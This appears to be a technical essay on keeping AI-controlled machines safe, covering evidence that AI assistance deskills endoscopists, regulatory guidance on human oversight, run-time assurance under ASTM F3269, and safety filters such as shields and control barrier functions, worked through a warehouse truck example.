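In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared only examinations without AI, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence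 interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors may have lost some skill or attention, but other things changed too. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for other patients, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers differences between the patients in the two periods a major concern, although Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for several of them. The doctors may also have searched faster because they were busier. They do most of their searching while withdrawing the camera, and Zhou notes that the study did not report how long this took.

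The results for the AI-assisted examinations add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, compared with 28.4% of examinations before they had AI, although the difference could be due to chance. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation, that AI looked useful in earlier trials partly because it had made the unassisted examinations worse. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

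A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again, and measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
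|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI clearly helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing it than before having it. However, some of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. The trial also took long enough for them to improve through ordinary practice, which could hide a loss of skill.

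Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had given it up, so any deskilling may be temporary. The Polish situation is more relevant to a safety barrier, because an operator who has been relying on the advice has to cope alone as soon as it fails. The Polish study also casts some doubt on the usual remedy of regular practice without the tool. After the AI arrived, the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it, and their detection rate fell anyway.

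Advice can still help on average. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it, although a three-month trial at Zhou's own hospital found no significant difference. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* also reports that doctors using AI removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, many of which probably didn't need removing. A hospital can reasonably accept a tool that helps on average, but the safety case for a human barrier depends on how people perform when the tool is wrong.

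### What guidance asks of human oversight

CISA's voluntary guidance makes people responsible for functional safety and advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. It also concludes that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions, because they can be unreliable and may fabricate information. But CISA acknowledges that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. Human oversight is therefore least effective in the fastest processes, which still need conventional protection.

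The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by the human's role. In a paper for a 2026 meeting, EASA describes Level 0 as automated information work that is not linked to decisions. Level 1 AI assists a person, and Level 2 AI acts or decides automatically under human oversight. Level 3 AI may operate with little or no real-time human intervention.

Unlike ISO/IEC's usage levels, these aviation levels don't depend on how the AI affects the safety function. A system that suggests a cheaper cruising altitude and one that warns of a collision could both be Level 1, although a wrong answer from the second is far more dangerous. A designer therefore can't use the aviation level to decide how much integrity the human barrier needs.

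In 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported that the proposal would help the industry prepare for Levels 1 and 2 and included guidance on human factors. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

That section of the Act includes Article 14, on human oversight, which will require providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and context of use. Article 26 adds duties for the organisations that use these systems.

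| What the person needs | CISA's advice | The AI Act's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Be cautious with AI that directly influences control | A stop button or similar means of interruption, with no set response time |
| Independent information | Train staff to check outputs with other sensors, including their own senses | The ability to interpret the output correctly, with no explicit demand for a separate source |
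| Authority | Give the operator control over disabling AI features | The ability to disregard, override or reverse the output |
| Practice | Keep up the skills for manual operation | Overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority |

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but the chest X-ray research suggests that awareness alone won't protect them. Independent information is probably more useful because it gives the attendant a reason to disagree with the model. CISA's advice is more specific on this point.

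Neither CISA nor Article 14 specifies how often the person must succeed. The warehouse owner could measure this with drills in which a battery reads hot on the thermometer but the model gives no warning. If attendants passed 29 drills in a row, the calculation used for the truck's detector would give 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1 in 10 such cases. The drills must be unannounced and run on ordinary shifts with different attendants, because people who expect a test will look at the thermometer.

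## Switching to a conventional backup: run-time assurance

When a hazard develops too fast for a person to intervene, a monitor and a conventional backup must do it. Aviation engineers have developed this pattern in detail, under the name run-time assurance, because they want to fly software that they cannot certify in the usual way.

### From Simplex to an aviation standard

In run-time assurance, a high-performance controller runs the system while a simpler, verified one stands by. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper that applies the pattern to teams of AI agents, a decision module switches to the verified controller whenever the system approaches the boundary of its safe envelope. The pattern predates the current interest in machine learning. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues about upgrading control software while a system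 is running, which used the name Simplex architecture. Sha discussed it for aerospace in "Using simplicity to control complexity" (2001).

Engineers then have to verify the simple controller, the decision module and the boundary, but not the complicated controller. However, they may let the complicated controller operate only where the simple one could still keep the system safe.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory was using the term run-time assurance by 2013, and later work added several backups to a single system. The standards organisation ASTM International published a standard for the idea, F3269, in 2017. The second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is F3269-21. ASTM dropped "flight" and "unmanned" from the title, although the text is still written mainly for unmanned aircraft. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the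 revision, explain that a designer may want to protect something smaller than the whole aircraft, such as its engine.

### The parts

ASTM contrasts run-time assurance with design-time assurance, in which developers show before an aircraft flies that each component is good enough. A "complex function" is anything that has not gone through accepted aerospace development practices. It may be a neural network or a commercial part whose maker will not release the source code. ASTM places four assured parts around it. The last column applies them to the truck, now driven by a learned controller.

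| ASTM's name | Task | On the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the ordinary work, without assurance | The learned controller, which steers and sets the speed |
| Input manager | Checks data before the other assured parts use them | Software that compares scanner readings with wheel speed |
| Safety monitor | Detects that the system may leave its safe state, and selects the source of the output | Logic that compares the clear distance ahead with a limit |
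| Switch | Passes on the output of the selected source | A relay that cuts off the controller's drive commands |
| Recovery function (the backup) | Keeps the system safe after the switch | The brakes |

The input manager first applies simple checks, such as whether a compass heading lies between 0 and 360 degrees. It then tests whether independent measurements are consistent. If the scanner reports a wall 4 metres ahead and the wheels are turning at 2 m/s, a reading a tenth of a second later should be about 3.8 metres. A wrong but plausible value will pass both tests. Finding trustworthy inputs becomes a separate problem when the monitor has to recognise people.

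ASTM lets the monitor watch the complex function's output, the behaviour of the whole machine, or both. The truck's monitor watches the whole machine, so it doesn't matter whether the truck is heading for someone because the network misread an image or because a memory chip failed. If there are several monitors, an arbitrator has to settle conflicts between them. If there are several backups, the monitor needs an order of priority, and ASTM suggests choosing the backup with the lowest-risk outcome.

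Only the monitor may control the switch, and there must be exactly one source of output at all times. The truck would coast if it had no source, even briefly, and two sources at once could make the motor work against the brakes. The backup may use only assured data, and its output must be ready when the monitor selects it.

Two limits govern the switch. The predefined bounds mark the edge of what is safe, and crossing them means that the run-time assurance has failed. The truck crosses its bound if it touches a person while still moving. The trigger threshold lies inside the bounds and is where the monitor switches to the backup, which has only the margin between the two limits in which to act.

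Either limit can be fixed or change during operation. A threshold that shrinks as the truck slows would avoid many needless stops. But the monitor has to recalculate it continually, and ASTM warns that changing limits may be imprecise and need an extra safety margin.

### Where the protection exists

ASTM asks the designer to calculate the operating conditions in which the arrangement works. For each backup, the designer finds the set of conditions in which it demonstrably keeps the system safe. For each monitor, the designer finds the set in which it demonstrably detects misbehaviour. With two of each, the coverage is:

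D(RTA) = (D(backup 1) ∪ D(backup 2)) ∩ (D(monitor 1) ∪ D(monitor 2))

In words, at least one backup and at least one monitor must work. Suppose the truck has one of each and the warehouse has three areas:

| Area | Does the monitor work? | Does the backup work? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry aisles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cold store | No, fog blocks the laser | Yes | No |
| Wet loading bay | Yes | No, the truck slides too far | No |

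The ASTM standard treats operation outside the covered set as out of scope and requires the designer to prevent it. Nagarajan and colleagues give two ways to deal with a gap: develop another monitor or backup, or give up operating there. A radar that works in fog would bring the cold store into the covered set. The simplest answer for the loading bay is to keep the truck out, but then an assured system has to determine where the truck is.

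The formula can mislead on its own because it doesn't account for time. Suppose a person 3 metres ahead is walking towards the truck at 1.6 m/s. If the truck brakes immediately, it stops after 1 second and 1 metre, while the person covers 1.6 metres, so they need 2.6 metres between them. The brakes and the scanner both work at 3 metres, so the covered set includes this point. But if 0.3 seconds pass before the brakes engage, the gap shrinks to 1.92 metres and the truck hits the person. The designer therefore has to calculate each backup's set for the moment it actually takes over.

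### What can happen after a trigger

ASTM describes four scenarios, each beginning with the complex function in control. In scenario a, the truck never crosses the trigger threshold and the learned controller keeps driving. In scenario b, somebody crosses the aisle and the brakes stop the truck. Once the person has walked on, the monitor returns control to the learned controller.

Scenario c begins the same way, but the cause doesn't go away. For example, if a fallen pallet blocks the aisle, the truck waits with its brakes on until somebody clears the pallet. ASTM counts this as safe operation. A truck only loses time, but an aircraft in scenario c needs a fail-operational backup.

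Scenario d is the only one of the four in which the run-time assurance fails. The backup cannot keep the system within the predefined bounds. The truck brakes on spilled oil, slides and hits someone.

### Trigger distance and latency

ASTM requires the designer to quantify every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. These delays include the time needed to detect that the system has crossed the threshold, select a backup, start it, switch to it and carry out the recovery.

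The truck's scanner was earlier set to trigger at 1.5 metres, which is enough for a person who stands still. A person walking towards the truck at 1.6 m/s would reach it while it was still moving at about 1.65 m/s, so the brakes would hardly have helped. The distance has to allow for both of them moving. With truck speed v, walking speed w and deceleration a:

trigger distance = (v + w) × latency + v²/2a + w × v/a

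The first term is the gap they close before the brakes engage. The second is the truck's braking distance, and the third is how far the person walks during the braking. Suppose a scan takes 0.1 seconds, the monitor's decision 0.05, the switch 0.05 and the build-up of brake pressure 0.1, which makes 0.3 seconds in all. Then:

3.6 × 0.3 + 1 + 1.6 = 3.68 metres

With a latency of 0.8 seconds, the result is:

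3.6 × 0.8 + 1 + 1.6 = 5.48 metres

Each tenth of a second of delay adds 36 centimetres to the clear space the truck needs ahead of it if a person is walking towards it, and 20 centimetres if the person is standing still. Because the scanner cannot distinguish a walking person from a stationary rack, the truck needs the larger distance whenever it travels at full speed.

### False alarms and chattering

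A designer could arrive at a latency of 0.8 seconds by trying to avoid false alarms. Suppose the scanner takes 10 readings a second and dust produces a false obstacle in 1 reading out of 100,000. That gives 0.36 false stops an hour, or about three in an eight-hour shift. If the monitor waited for a second reading to confirm the first, and the errors were independent, there would be almost no false stops.

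Dust hangs in the air, though, so the next reading is likely to be wrong too. If a cloud can last half a second, the monitor has to wait for five more readings, which raises the latency from 0.3 to 0.8 seconds. This delay requires a longer trigger distance, so the truck makes fewer needless stops for dust but more for people it would never have reached.

ASTM recommends setting the threshold so that the false alarm rate is acceptable and writing that rate into the larger system's specification, but it gives no figure for an acceptable rate. This recommendation is weaker than the rule on timing, because ASTM uses "shall" for what a designer must do to comply and "should" for best practice.

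Another recommendation concerns chattering, or frequent switching back and forth. Suppose a person walks ahead of the truck in the same direction, again at 1.6 m/s. The truck gains 0.4 metres a second until the gap falls to 3.7 metres, then brakes. The gap soon widens past 3.7 metres, the monitor returns control, the truck speeds up, and the cycle repeats.

The usual solution is to set a separate, more cautious threshold for returning control. If the monitor waits until the gap is 6 metres, the truck needs nearly six seconds at full speed to close it again. ASTM leaves the method to the designer but requires that switching between sources cause no adverse transients, such as a jerk that throws the load off the forks.

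### The level of the bounding parts

Nagarajan and colleagues give a rule for how carefully engineers must develop the assured parts. The monitor, switch and backup that bound the complex function need the assurance level that the function would have needed if it had to be safe by itself. If a fault in the function could cause a catastrophe, for example, these parts need level A, the strictest for aircraft functions.

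The published ASTM standard is less explicit, but its effect is much the same. It requires the necessary level of assurance and recommends deriving that level from the hazard that a failure of the complex function would cause.

The truck's scanner, logic, switch and brakes must therefore achieve SIL 2 together, as though the learned controller contributed nothing. The pattern moves the requirement to parts that engineers know how to assure, without lowering it.

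Run-time assurance also makes updates easier. Developers can retrain or replace the network without changing the assured parts, and ASTM intends such upgrades to need as little new approval as possible. Developers still have to monitor the demand rate, since a worse network may trigger the brakes more often. ASTM therefore warns designers not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for good design of the complex function.

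Run-time assurance assumes that the monitor and backup are simpler than the learned component they guard. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, identifies a potential problem: whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. They can for a truck that only has to keep its distance from objects, but the question is much harder to answer when the hazard depends on what the objects are.

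### A pilot as the unassured function

ASTM's first worked example is the automatic ground collision avoidance system that the US Air Force has fitted to F-16 fighters. The example contains no machine learning, and the pilot is treated as the unassured function. A licence is evidence of skill, but on rare occasions a pilot may be disoriented or unconscious and unable to react to the approaching ground.

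The system lets the pilot fly until impact is imminent. It then hands the aircraft to an autopilot, which performs a recovery manoeuvre, and returns control to the pilot when the aircraft is no longer heading for nearby terrain. If the pilot is still unconscious, the aircraft may descend again, and the system must intervene again.

A rough calculation shows why timing matters even more here than in the warehouse. The figures are invented. An aircraft dives at 30 degrees and 200 m/s, and the autopilot can bend its path upwards with an acceleration of 40 m/s². The path is then part of a circle with a radius of 200²/40 = 1,000 metres, and the height lost in levelling out is:

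1,000 × (1 − cos 30°) = 134 metres

Each second of delay before the pull-up loses another 200 × sin 30° = 100 metres of altitude. The threshold still has to be as late as the manoeuvre allows, because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and a system with a generous margin would take the controls away too often to be of much use to them.

The F-16 system is good evidence that engineers can build the pattern and that an operator will put it into service, but it is weaker evidence for learned components. Trained pilots rarely fly into the ground, so the backup is rarely needed, whereas a poor neural network might trigger it daily. ASTM also gives no count of crashes prevented or false activations, which a designer would need to estimate a failure rate.

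### Other backups for aircraft

Pilots can also be the backup. One of ASTM's examples is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, an assured recovery function takes over, and the pilot can disengage the autopilot as a second line of defence. Another example is an experimental aircraft with an adaptive neural controller, which has relied on a safety pilot as its catch-all backup for about two decades.

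That is reasonable in a flight test, where the safety pilot expects trouble and has no other task. In ordinary service, it is hard for a human backup to be ready the moment it is needed, as the design requires, especially after coming to rely on the automation.

An unmanned aircraft allows the cruder solution of ending the flight, which may be safe enough with nobody aboard and empty land below. In a feasibility study on cargo delivery, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) used run-time assurance to enforce a geofence, a boundary that the aircraft must not cross. If the aircraft does cross it, the assured parts terminate the flight before it reaches a populated area.

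In Cofer's demonstration at the avionics company Collins Aerospace, a neural network estimated the position of a runway or taxiway centre line from camera images, and an aircraft on the ground steered by that estimate. Three conventional monitors separately calculated how far the aircraft had strayed from the centre line, one using satellite navigation, one conventional image processing and one inertial sensors. A selector used the monitor with the highest confidence, and the assured part of the system could command the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or stop.

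To provoke errors, the engineers trained the network badly. They trained it only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, then trained it only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitor intervened to maintain safety. These runs show that the switch works when the network is plainly wrong, but not how often monitoring would miss a subtler error.

The slow command is also useful away from runways because it shortens the stopping distance and gives the monitor time to reduce its uncertainty before commanding a halt. At 1 m/s, the truck's trigger distance is only 3.1 metres with a latency of 0.8 seconds. A truck that slowed at the first suspicious reading could therefore wait for the dust to clear.

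### A neural network with a table of its own mistakes

ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, uses an unusual variant of the pattern. The original design uses a lookup table rather than a neural network. The table maps the positions and speeds of the two aircraft to one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It takes up more than 2 GB, according to *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a tool for verifying neural networks. By comparison, a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

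Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table, and *Reluplex* reports that 45 of them fit into less than 3 MB. Networks trained this way make mistakes in states where safety depends on the answer. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), agreement with the table was only about 57% to 70% in the states that call for an avoidance manoeuvre. A good average can hide this, because the answer is nearly always "clear of conflict" when aircraft are far apart, and a network can earn most of its score from those states.

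Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, proposed keeping the parts of the table that the network gets wrong. They divided the possible encounters into 304,000 boxes, each covering a small range of distances and angles. For each box, verification tools checked whether every advisory the network could give was also one the table gives in that box. A fast, approximate tool took about 15 minutes, and exact solvers then took two days or more to check the boxes it left undecided. Any box that failed went into a "safety net" with its table entries.

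In flight, a check module looks up whether the current encounter lies in one of the stored boxes. If it does, the aircraft follows the table; otherwise, it follows the network. The system does not have to detect mistakes as they happen, because the engineers have found them all beforehand. The only delay is the time needed for the lookup.

Their two chosen networks agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases. Christensen and colleagues report that the networks took up 122 MB and 218 MB, and the safety net well under 1 MB. Together they would fit into the computer, which is too small for the table alone. However, the check covered only one pair of aircraft speeds and encounters in which the aircraft were already at the same height.

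Christensen and colleagues extended the approach to two simplified, open-source systems, one that turns the aircraft and one that makes it climb or descend. They tested the networks at every point of the table and stored each error in a safety net. Together, the network and safety net were almost a thousand times smaller than the table for turning and more than ten times smaller for climbing or descending, and they were correct at every point. Even a very poor network would be safe under this scheme, but it would need a larger safety net.

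The guarantee covers only the tested points, whereas the boxes of Damour and colleagues cover whole regions. A real aircraft is nearly always somewhere between the points. A designer could round the measurements to the nearest point first, but would then have to show that the rounding is safe. The full ACAS tables are also up to 10,000 times larger than the ones in this study.

Either version guarantees only that the system does what the table prescribes. The method solves a shortage of memory. It works because somebody had already written down the right answer for every encounter, and nobody could write such a table for the truck's camera images.

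### The standard's position in 2026

The 2021 edition of F3269 is still current. ASTM listed it as active in March 2026, and the document history in a June copy of ASTM's entry shows no later edition.

The regulators' position is less settled. In 2020, Cofer said the goal was to get the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to agree that monitors built to the standard are sufficient, so that a manufacturer could keep developing the complex function without recertifying the aircraft. When ASTM finished the second edition, no accepted guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with such functions. The FAA and EASA have since issued initial guidance on AI in aviation, and *GURU* describes a joint process standard from the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE as still in development. Neither regulator seems to have announced formal acceptance of F3269-21 in 2025 or 2026, so an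 applicant should expect to argue for the architecture case by case.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, use Simplex as the last layer of protection for robots and vehicles that contain large language or vision models. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) instead applies control barrier functions to the VISTA F-16 jet. These functions correct a command without switching to another controller.

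*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) points out that F3269 protects one machine at a time and has no way to tell the others why a machine has switched to its backup. This limitation would also matter in a warehouse with many trucks. The paper proposes that each drone's monitor also report the drone's health to the swarm, which then replans. The extra hardware restricts the design to drones of more than 10 kilograms. A truck could carry it easily, and the other trucks would receive warning of a blocked aisle before they queue behind the stopped one.

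## Limiting the outputs of a learned controller

A safety filter is a supervisor that checks every command from the learned controller and changes only the unsafe ones, by no more than necessary. The learned controller stays in control, and most of its commands pass through unaltered. A filter suits small errors better than switching to a backup does. If a warehouse truck approaches a rack slightly too fast, for example, the filter can slow it down instead of stopping it in the aisle.

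### Fixed limits

The simplest filters are range limits, which keep a command between two values, and rate limits, which restrict how fast it can change. The 0.3 m/s cap during pallet pickup is a range limit. A rate limit on the steering could prevent a swerve that throws the load off the forks. The designer shouldn't apply one to the brakes, because it would delay an emergency stop.

Such limits take a few lines of conventional code, which a reviewer can check completely. But they restrict only the command, which the machine may not follow exactly. In the F-16 flights described in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, software kept the commanded load factor (the multiple of normal weight that the pilot feels) between 0.2 and 4 g. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the command stayed within the limits, but the measured load factor overshot them by fractions of a g.

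A fixed limit also ignores the surroundings. A speed of 2 m/s is fine in an empty aisle and too fast 1 metre from a rack. The designer can make the cap depend on the clear distance. With a latency of 0.3 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², a truck 1 metre from a fixed obstacle must satisfy:

0.3v + v²/(2 × 2) ≤ 1, so v ≤ 1.49 m/s

The filter caps the truck's speed at √(0.36 + 4d) − 0.6 m/s, where d is the clear distance in metres. The cap equals the truck's full speed of 2 m/s at 1.6 metres, so the filter must start to act at that distance. The cap falls to about 1.5 m/s at one metre and 0.9 m/s at half a metre.

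### Shields

No single cap can express a rule about a sequence of actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute a filter for such rules in advance. The method is meant for reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by trial and error to maximise a reward.

One example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and 1 to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. A learned controller is meant to save energy within these rules.

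The designer writes the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what may happen and when, and adds a coarse finite-state model of the tank. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the environment sets the worst water flow the model allows, the controller sets a valve position, and the controller loses if it ever breaks a rule. In this example the game has 602 states. The algorithm finds all the states from which the controller can avoid ever breaking a rule, and the shield blocks any action that might lead out of them.

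The resulting shield prevents the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds of maximum inflow add 6 litres, which would bring the tank from 93 to 99, the highest safe level in the model. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed can drain 3 litres.

A shield can give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Replacement also works with a controller that nobody can retrain. Either way, the shield blocks only actions that could break a rule in the model. If a leak drains 2 litres a second, a valve that closes at 4 litres can leave the tank dry, and the proof does not cover this case because the model excluded it.

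### Control barrier functions

Speeds and distances vary continuously, and dividing them into enough discrete states quickly becomes impractical. Control barrier functions avoid the division. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the safe set with a function h of the machine's state, which is positive inside the set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The commands must satisfy:

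dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as a constant times h. The closer the machine is to the edge of the safe set, the more slowly h may fall, and at the edge it may not fall at all. If the commands always satisfy this condition, a machine that starts in the safe set stays there.

The filter then looks for the command u that differs least from the learned controller's proposal:

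minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

For a broad class of machines, the condition is linear in u, so the problem is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly.

For the truck, h can be the spare distance, meaning the clear distance minus the stopping distance:

h = d − 0.3v − v²/4

Suppose the truck is 2 metres from a rack and travelling at 1.5 m/s, so its spare distance h is 0.99 metres. With α(h) = 1 × h, the truck may lose spare distance at up to 0.99 metres per second, but at constant speed it loses 1.5. Each 1 m/s² of braking shortens the stopping distance by 0.3 + 1.5/2 = 1.05 metres per second, so the truck must brake at no less than (1.5 − 0.99)/1.05 = 0.49 m/s². If the learned controller's output would hold the speed constant, the filter brakes at 0.49 m/s² instead. If the output is braking at 0.8 m/s², the filter leaves it unchanged.

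The constant determines how early the filter intervenes. If it were 2, the truck could keep its speed at this point but would have to brake harder later. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) consider this tuning useful for industrial systems, where older filters typically intervene only at the edge of the set. They also offer a faster learned approximation of their filter, but the guarantee covers only the exact version.

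The F-16 tests used a variant that needs no optimisation. It mixes the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and the backup's share rises from nearly 0 far inside the safe set to 1 at the edge. When the pilot tried to fly through an altitude floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, the aircraft stayed between them. It bobbed up and down near the limits as control shifted between the pilot and the backup, and the filter began to act rather far from the floor. All 14 test points succeeded, which is good evidence that the method works on a real aircraft. But the filter supervised a human pilot, so the flights don't show how a learned controller would behave under it.

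### An envelope for road traffic

On a road, the obstacle is usually another vehicle, and the safe distance depends on what its driver does. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, sets out rules for this case called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS does not restrict a learned planner while the car keeps its safe distances. Once a distance becomes too short, the car must respond in a prescribed way, for example by braking at no less than a set rate.

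For a car at speed v following another at speed w, the safe distance is:

vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B

The following car takes ρ seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to a in that time. It then brakes at no less than b, while the car in front brakes at no more than B. Suppose both travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s². The safe distance is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the designer instead assumes b = 6 m/s², the distance falls to 22 metres, so the guarantee depends on how well the values are chosen.

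The truck's cap of 1.5 m/s omitted the acceleration term because it assumed that the truck holds its speed during the latency. If the truck may still be accelerating at 1 m/s² when the filter intervenes, the cap at 1 metre falls to about 1.2 m/s.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that cars following RSS do not collide in the longitudinal direction (along the lane). But according to *Vision Zero* (2019), the guarantees depend on all road users complying with the rules. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes the aim as never causing an accident, since one car cannot ensure absolute safety by its own behaviour.

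That is a reasonable aim on a public road, because a car that allowed for every possible mistake by others could hardly move, but it is weaker than what a safety function normally has to achieve. The truck's target covers every collision with a person, including one who broke the warehouse rules. A designer who uses RSS must therefore estimate how often others break the rules and include the resulting accidents in the risk assessment.

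### A battery monitor that covers only some failures

A filter can only correct errors that fall outside its limits. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg et al., 2025) examines this problem in a neural network that estimates how full a car's battery is. If the estimate is too low, the charger may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and, in the worst case, release gas into the passenger compartment. A conventional monitor reads voltage and temperature and can block the estimate to prevent overheating.

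Skoglund and colleagues warn that the monitor can take over the safety requirements only if it can intervene in every failure mode of the network. Otherwise some requirements still apply to the network, and its developers still need evidence that a learned component meets them.

Their own monitor handles only some of the failure modes. A range limit would not catch an estimate stuck at 60%, for example, because 60% is an ordinary value. They leave some detection of stuck, offset and oscillating estimates to the network's side of the design, where they apply ISO/PAS 8800 in addition to ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard.

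To see how the network fails, Skoglund and colleagues forced single bits in its input data to 0 or 1 for a whole discharge cycle. Voltage faults caused the largest errors in the estimate, followed by current and temperature faults. Yet forcing bits to 0 distorted the temperature data most, so an engineer couldn't have ranked the dangerous faults from the inputs alone. The study supports their warning better than it supports the monitor, whose effectiveness they left to future work. The experiment also covered only one network and no charging cycles, although overcharging is the main hazard.

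### Where the guarantee breaks

The proofs behind shields and barrier functions assume that the model of the machine is right. Suppose the truck is travelling at the permitted 1.49 m/s, 1 metre from a rack, but a wet floor halves its braking to 1 m/s². It needs 1.55 metres to stop, so it hits the rack at about 1 m/s. The F-16's overshoots had a similar cause, since its real actuators were more complicated than those in the model. *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports that a drone flying down a cluttered hallway slightly crossed the edge of its safe set, and attributes this to modelling errors and changing observations.

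Ames and colleagues point out that the barrier condition drives a machine back into the safe set if noise or modelling errors push it out. This helps if the edge of the set includes a margin, as it did for the drone, which still met its original constraints, but not if crossing the edge means hitting somebody. The designer therefore has to assume the worst braking the truck may have anywhere it is allowed to drive.

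Learning the model from data makes this harder. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the consequences of actions, notes that errors can accumulate as a model predicts further ahead. A planner that searches for the best outcome may also favour the actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically.

The guarantee also holds only if a safe command always exists. A truck travelling at 2 m/s, 1 metre from the rack, has no safe command because it needs 1.6 metres to stop even under full braking. The filter must keep the truck from reaching such states, so the safe set must exclude some states in which no limit has been broken yet. Ames and colleagues construct the safe set from an evasive manoeuvre. A state belongs to the set if the manoeuvre, started there, never breaks a limit. Using full braking as the manoeuvre gives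 the truck's h.

Several limits can conflict. The truck may have to brake for a rack while another truck follows too closely behind. The optimisation then has no solution because no command satisfies both conditions, and the designer must decide beforehand how the system responds, usually by switching to the brakes. Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026) add in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that general-purpose solvers do not directly distinguish a problem without a solution from a failure of the solver. Their algorithm tests exactly whether a safe command exists and finishes in a limited number of steps, which makes it easier to verify. But it handles only one safety condition at a time, so it would not resolve the conflict between the rack and the following truck.

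Finally, the filter needs an accurate estimate of the state. If the scanner reads 1.2 metres when the rack is 1 metre away, the filter allows 1.67 m/s and the truck hits the rack at about 0.9 m/s, even though every calculation is correct. The designer can subtract the scanner's largest error from each reading, but cannot correct in this way for a person the sensors miss altogether. Zheng and colleagues warn that uncertainty in perception inevitably carries over into the description of the world that later checks rely on.

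### Training a controller to rely on its filter

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, found that adding the filter only after training often makes the controller perform worse, because it keeps proposing commands that the filter changes. The machine may switch rapidly between the controller's commands and the filter's. In simulations and experiments with a small drone, training with the filter in place let the controller learn to account for it.

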